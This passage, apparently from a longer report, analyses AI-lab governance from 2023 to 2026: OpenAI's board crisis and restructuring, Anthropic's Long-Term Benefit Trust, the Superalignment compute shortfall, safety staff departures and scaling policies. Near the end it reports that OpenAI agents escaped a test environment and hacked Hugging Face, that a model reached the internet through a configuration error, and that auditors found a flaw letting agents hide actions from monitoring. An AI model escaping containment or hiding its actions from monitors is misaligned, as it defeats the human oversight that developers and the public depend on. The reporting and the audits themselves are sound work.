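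Toner gave her account two months later on *The TED AI Show*, a podcast. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. According to Toner, the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked. Taylor replied that he was disappointed to see her return to these issues, and pointed to the lawyers' findings.

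The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. Directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them about safety processes have a safety problem, even if no particular product worries them. The accounts differ on whether Altman's conduct was bad enough to justify firing him. Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI commissioned the review and chose how much of it to publish, and Toner was defending a decision that had led to her losing her board seat.

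In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. His testimony supports Toner's claim that the complaint was about honesty and had built up over time.

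But Sutskever also said that much of his evidence had come from Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

He also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the merger did not happen. The Charter had described OpenAI helping a careful rival that was about to reach AGI, but the directors considered joining one during a crisis, when most of the staff were about to revolt.

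### Why legal power was not enough

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they reversed their decision because they could not run the company without its staff.

Many employees had a financial reason to sign, because the dismissal threatened a planned sale in which they could cash in shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Many also admired Altman, and some may have feared for their careers if he came back and found their names missing from the letter. Refusing became awkward once most colleagues had signed, so the 700 signatures are weaker evidence of what people privately thought than they appear.

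Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Most of them could carry on the same work together for an employer that was not bound by the Charter, instead of scattering among many companies or starting a new one. This made their threat stronger than the threat of an ordinary strike.

According to Sutskever, Toner said during the crisis that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible reading of the Charter, but only if destroying the company would stop the work or move it somewhere safer. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the non-profit would have lost its influence over the technology, even though it had kept its principles.

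The board weakened its position by not explaining why it had fired Altman. Staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not say what he had done. Toner later said the directors had kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had found out. That was a good reason to surprise him on the Friday, but a poor reason to give no examples of his conduct over the weekend, when he already knew he had been fired. The directors may have been protecting sources such as Murati, or worrying about lawsuits.

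Others think the directors did the job badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. Murati's signature on the letter showed that they had also not secured a successor who would stand by them. On this view the episode is mostly evidence about four inexperienced people, not about boards in general. Directors with a documented case, a committed successor and Microsoft's support might have won.

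The criticism of the directors' conduct is largely fair, but it does little to show that the design was sound. To succeed, the directors would have had to prepare in secret while also gaining the support of an investor whose interests the board was supposed to be able to override. They would then have had to persuade employees to accept a possible loss. A board that needs all this to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker than its formal powers suggest, and it would be weaker still if it wanted to stop a profitable model.

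Toner and McCauley, who had been among the people best placed to make the company strategy work, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate AI. Taylor and Summers published a reply rejecting their account of OpenAI.

### What the attorneys general kept

The next threat to the non-profit's control was Altman's plan to end it, which became public in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI then raised $6.6 billion on terms that made a change urgent. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profits.

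In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the non-profit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, examined the plan. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the non-profit would stay in control after all. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting.

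In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), critics who had opposed the plan from the start judged the final structure much better than the first proposal, but still contrary to the charity's purpose. The old duty to put the mission before profit now applies only to decisions about safety and security, where the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all. On everything else, including lobbying, they may weigh the mission against those interests.

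The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair must be a director of the non-profit who does not sit on the company's board. It is hard to judge how far the committee would go, because a September 2024 document that apparently describes its powers is not public. In 2025 the committee also relied on part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and the critics urged OpenAI to give it full-time staff and outside experts.

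The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The non-profit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if it opposed removing a director and every share voted, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. Microsoft, with 27%, could block it alone. This makes it hard for investors to vote out directors who put safety first, as long as the non-profit wants to keep them.

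It is uncertain whether the non-profit's board would act as a check on the company, because the two boards overlap so heavily. At first all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required a second separate director within a year, and annual training for directors who serve on both boards. Critics thought that even conscientious people would struggle to keep the two duties apart, and that if most directors were loyal mainly to the company, the non-profit's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would mean little.

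The non-profit also lost its sole right to govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence had once excluded, and to receive profits above the caps. In exchange it got its $130 billion stake and a warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The critics worried that the warrant would reward the non-profit for preferring speed when caution would serve the public better. They had a point, since a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, and holding back products would make that value much harder to reach.

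The attorneys general can now follow events more closely. Executives must be available to meet them every quarter, a non-profit committee must be available twice a year, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the non-profit's rights. The company also had to adopt the Charter as its working principles, which may be why the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website after Altman published new ones in 2026. But the Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the critics did not think adopting it legally bound the company to the assist clause.

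Officials thus preserved much of what the board could no longer defend alone. Former employees and campaigners supplied arguments, and the officials had bargaining power because OpenAI, having started as a charity, needed their consent. An attorney general has much less bargaining power over a company that began with ordinary investors.

Musk, a donor, sued to enforce the mission himself rather than rely on the board. He asked the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and award $150 billion in damages, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

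The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, but the trial produced evidence about how that purpose changed, including Brockman's private work journals. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need investors and a for-profit arm. The verdict warns other donors that promises about a distant goal may take years to fail visibly, and by then it can be too late to sue.

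### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's governance from the inside, and Dario Amodei had written most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When investors and clients asked in November 2023 whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't.

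Anthropic has an ordinary board, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of the directors. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained in 2023, five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold special Class T shares that let them elect and remove a number of directors that grows over time. Anthropic must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company. It expected the Trust to deal with questions about extreme risks, such as whether the company tests future models carefully for catastrophic dangers, and to stay out of ordinary business.

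The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, and a spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that this would remain true even after the Trust gained its full powers. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to do it, or replace those directors with others who would.

| | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its 2026 listing |
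|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The non-profit's board chose its own members | The non-profit appoints the company's directors | The Trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the rest |
| What directors must put first | The mission | The mission on safety and security, otherwise a balance | A balance of mission, shareholders and others affected |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The non-profit's board | The company's board | The company's board |

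The extra step at Anthropic makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it also gives management more time to resist. It gives investors and staff someone on the board who must consider their interests. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. Asked whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic, she answered "Yes, I think we could".

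Stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement if a large enough supermajority votes for it. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages in its announcement. It called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. A failsafe is reasonable for a new design, but it also lets stockholders bypass the trustees.

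Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, while the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote. New shareholders therefore cannot outvote either the Trust or the founders. This shields the company from investors who want it to hurry, but the founders include its chief executive and president, whom the Trust is supposed to check.

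The Trust's control of a majority of the board has weakened one ordinary check on them. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so Anthropic need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two outsiders, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

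Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who included Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Trustees now choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that by October 2026 only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the first group. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. They have standing and experience running institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI alignment.

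The fifth seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the prospect of a senior job there is one, and the rules on shareholdings do not cover it. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient with the company.

So far the Trust has visibly used its powers to elect directors, but it does not appear to have removed one or publicly opposed management. The company may have behaved well, the trustees may have won arguments in private, or they may have been reluctant to confront management.

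If they ever do, they will face much the same pressures as OpenAI's directors did. Anthropic's employees own shares they can now begin to sell. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic would still owe this money if its directors delayed an important model.

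## What safety staff could do after ChatGPT

Safety staff had no vote, unlike OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees. They had to rely on persuasion, and when that failed they could leave or go public. InstructGPT had shown only that OpenAI would adopt safety work that improved its product. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date to research on aligning superintelligent AI, which meant giving up compute it could have used for its products.

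### Superalignment and the 20% promise

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and wrote that such systems could lead to human extinction. The research plan was mostly the one Leike had published in 2022. The team also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods detected them.

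OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over the next four years. Leike at the time called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The promise was much smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power "secured to date", meaning by July 2023, and OpenAI's supply was growing fast. OpenAI also never explained how to count the 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody knew whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

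Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, and its supply then tripled every year. The tripling is only an assumption, chosen to show the effect of growth. The team's share of everything OpenAI had would then be:

| Year | OpenAI's supply | 20 units each year | 5 units each year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
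| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even if OpenAI had kept the most generous version of the promise, safety would have received about 2% of its computing power over the four years, or about 5% if the supply had only doubled each year. A company that doesn't know its future supply has a reason to promise a fixed amount, and 20 units in the first year would have been a lot of computing power for a team that grew to about 25 people. But the team wanted to study the most capable models, and a fixed amount would allow fewer experiments as those models grew.

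Another loophole was that OpenAI could have counted work done elsewhere in the company, since it had promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute.

### What the team received

According to about six people familiar with the team, it never got close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. It received far less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra computing power between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not reply to Kahn.

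A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That would fit only the version of the promise in which most of the computing power came in the fourth year, and the team lasted less than a year.

In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage ruled out the team's more ambitious ideas.

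Five sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his place on the board. He never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. Either way, the team could not enforce the company's public promise, and researchers still needed a powerful patron.

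Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other work. In his resignation posts, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and replied that safety work should concentrate on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building, with much less weight on theoretical ways of making future models safe. This view is reasonable, and many alignment researchers would accept part of it. It could explain why OpenAI's leaders lost interest in the team, but not why they had promised it so much ten months earlier.

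Kahn's sources were anonymous and some probably had grievances, but they agreed with one another and with what Leike said under his own name, so the evidence that OpenAI fell far short is strong. The evidence about motives is weaker because none of the executives who refused the requests has publicly explained why.

### Leaving, and what leavers could say

By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named seven more safety researchers who had left, as well as John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders. The policy researcher Miles Brundage left that October, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Leike had ended his posts with an appeal to the people who stayed, telling them they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed (Goldman, 2024), but each departure left fewer people inside to do so.

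OpenAI's exit agreements also forbade former staff to criticise the company or to mention that the ban existed. Staff who refused to sign would lose shares they had already earned, and OpenAI could take back the shares of those who signed and then broke the agreement. Wei Dai thought Holden Karnofsky should have asked about such terms while he was on OpenAI's board. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly, declined to sign.

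After the news site Vox published the terms in May, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and promised to change the paperwork. This gain for staff came within days of the press coverage, after the terms had stood for years. Former employees who took their complaint outside the company got further on this than people inside apparently had.

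In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter that became known as "right to warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the technology, and they wanted protection from retaliation. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

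Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but giving few details. They had a fair excuse, since they were complaining about confidentiality. But readers could not tell whether the signatories were describing a dangerous decision or a general unease, and officials could not act on either without more information.

### From asking employers to asking Washington

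Employees who stayed had some success on politics. In spring 2026 OpenAI staff challenged the company over its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. On 1 June, shortly after a tense meeting with the head of global affairs, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the employees.

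The staff mainly won a statement from OpenAI, in which the company denied being a "corporate funder" with "a say", as one of the fund's operatives had described it. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees then gave more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports stricter safety rules. That was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

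In another campaign, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist American military pressure for looser limits on the use of AI. Resisting would be expensive for the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that both were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, especially the development of AI systems that design their own successors. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories wanted the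 option of a pause later, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

The employees' open letter had support from company leaders. Dario Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing was therefore much less risky than in 2024, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how far staff were willing to oppose their employers.

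The letter is better evidence about the strategy of influencing companies from within. Many signatories worked where the AI risk community had hoped to have allies, and some ran the companies. They concluded that "intense competitive pressure" stopped any single lab from slowing down, the problem that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled in 2013, so they asked a government to solve it. Critics of the strategy can read this as an admission that inside influence was not enough. Defenders can reply that officials were more likely to listen because the request came from more than a thousand people who build these systems, and that few of them would have made such a request in 2016.

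### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon went further than the July signatories and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He trained new models and was not on the safety staff. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that he was leaving the industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

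Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its safety work sincere, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AGI without government intervention or a slowdown across the industry. This is a more damaging criticism of the company strategy than Leike's complaint that OpenAI had neglected its safety team, a problem that a better-run company could fix.

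Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years was more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic deserves credit that he could publish this and keep his job, but his case also suggests that candour inside a lab does not by itself slow the lab down.

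Altman told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company might pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. Amodei published his essay on slowing the frontier days later. Coxon may have led both men to speak sooner, but he can't have been the main cause, since Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials in July and Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism in June.

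### Who caused the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work in 2026, and the timing suggests that incidents were the main reason. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which Altman said forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also attributed this to an unreleased model's escape. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

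Safety staff may still have influenced what happened next. A company can respond to a breach by fixing the hole and carrying on, but OpenAI's chief scientist publicly favoured voluntary slowdowns. Nobody knows what its leaders would have done without him and the safety teams, because no developer without such people had a comparable breach. OpenAI also had other reasons to stop, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the breach to its own tests, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

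Nolan quotes OpenAI as saying that the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype never meant for release, so shutting it down took no product off the market.

Delaying a product is expensive for an AI company. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted access to it because the US government forced it to. The best candidate for a delay influenced by safety staff is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release OpenAI shelved after internal safety tests, according to press reports in late September. Staff had to run those tests, and someone senior had to accept the result. But OpenAI made this decision after months of breaches and public alarm, so it doesn't show that the same staff with the same results could have stopped a release in a quiet year.

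### Who gets to tell the story

Companies decide which of their internal disputes become public, and they have reason to publicise those that ended in caution. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 over limits on publishing. He wrote to colleagues that his team was becoming the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Accounts from people who resign have the opposite bias, since most of them lost an argument. A researcher who persuades a manager to delay a launch usually stays, and confidentiality keeps the success private. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how often staff get their way. Superalignment is a more informative case because OpenAI had published a figure in advance, and several people could compare it with what the team received.

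Outside auditors could correct both biases if they had enough access, but companies can fire the staff who deal with them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

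OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said she was accused of reading an executive's email through access OpenAI had given her and then failed to remove. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in a joint letter the three denied leaking and wrote that such abrupt dismissals made colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot publish, but the dismissals could have much the same effect on other staff either way.

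The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut back METR's access. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did publish findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for three weeks.

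## Company safety promises and lobbying, 2023 to 2026

Influencing one company through its board or staff does little to make its rivals more cautious. From 2023, one developer's caution could spread to the rest in two ways. Companies could copy one another's safety promises, or governments could turn those promises into law.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do if its models became dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who had left OpenAI's board two years earlier, spent much of his time that autumn working to persuade companies to adopt similar policies.

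Anthropic named dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and tested its models for them. If a model had one, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if they weren't ready. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what models several generations away would need.

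People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A threshold of this kind is also easier to apply than OpenAI's assist clause, because the company only has to test its own models, not estimate a rival's chances of success.

Anthropic first had to act on the policy in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards and that their cost was reasonable. This is the company's own account, but it is some of the best evidence that a written promise changed what a lab did, because blocking answers does not make a product more attractive to most customers.

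OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish their own frameworks. Anthropic takes some credit for this, probably rightly, though the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its 2023 summit.

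Dario Amodei calls this process a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes one way it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that applicants might cite a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. This method is also better at spreading practices that help with hiring than ones that make a company lose its lead.

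### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old version as including a commitment to pause. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarises three of the thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

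| If a model can... | Anthropic will, whatever others do | Anthropic thinks every developer should |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses and send officials policy recommendations | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with much tighter security |
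| Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish risk reports that an outsider reviews | Make the same case for leading states and for insiders, including its own chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation in the first row but does not guarantee that it will meet the one in the third, where the danger is greatest. It has also added risk reports every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments".

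Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and newer models were out before it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and US policy had come to favour growth and competitiveness. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the think tank RAND found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

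Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have considered it when it made the pledge in 2023, since Armstrong and colleagues had modelled the problem ten years before. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before competition had tested it. Ambiguous tests are a poor reason for giving up a pledge to pause, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as if it were. Anthropic says it did this when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

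In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He also thought the company had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Another critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

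Defenders can point out that earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Openly dropping the pledge was also better than keeping it and defining ASL-4 so loosely that Anthropic never had to pause. A company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong reason not to declare it, so dropping the pledge may make Anthropic's risk reports more candid. But outsiders had relied on the pledge because it limited Anthropic's discretion, which candid reports don't do.

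Anthropic kept some promises that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If every company adopted such a condition, each would wait for evidence about the others, so the promises would have little effect until somebody could check what the companies were doing.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its staff and members write technical guidance on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, but it does not check whether companies keep their safety promises. With philanthropic donors, it also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

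In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company that discovers a way around a model's safeguards can warn the others before criminals try it on their models.

Sharing information through the Forum benefits every member, which is why competitors can agree to it. But members don't promise to delay a model when another member reports a dangerous capability, and outsiders can't see how much the companies share. The Forum solves a simpler problem than the race, because a company loses little by warning others about a security flaw but could lose its lead by holding back a model.

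### The turn to governments in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, part of the AI risk community stopped relying mainly on the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked labs in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban the same month. In May the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement, which Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed.

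No government imposed a pause, but several acted within a year:

- In July and September 2023 President Biden's White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including outside testing of their models before release.
- On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government.
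- Two days later Britain opened the Bletchley summit, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models.
- In December negotiators for the European Union agreed on the AI Act, with special duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

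The view that officials would not listen was wrong about 2023. It may have been right about 2016, since by 2023 officials had used ChatGPT and their voters were talking about it. But the speed of the response suggests that the community had underrated how quickly official interest could change, and it had few demands ready when that happened. In 2020, for example, Luke Muehlhauser's team at Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals.

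The worry that early rules would be hard to repeal also looks weaker. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, so the only federal rule that bound all the leading American developers lasted less than 15 months. But an executive order is easier to undo than a statute, and the European law is still in force.

Voluntary commitments remained, but Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argued that regulators had to close the gaps in them. One of its models was FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Askell and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson from the nuclear industry in 2019.

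### For and against the state laws

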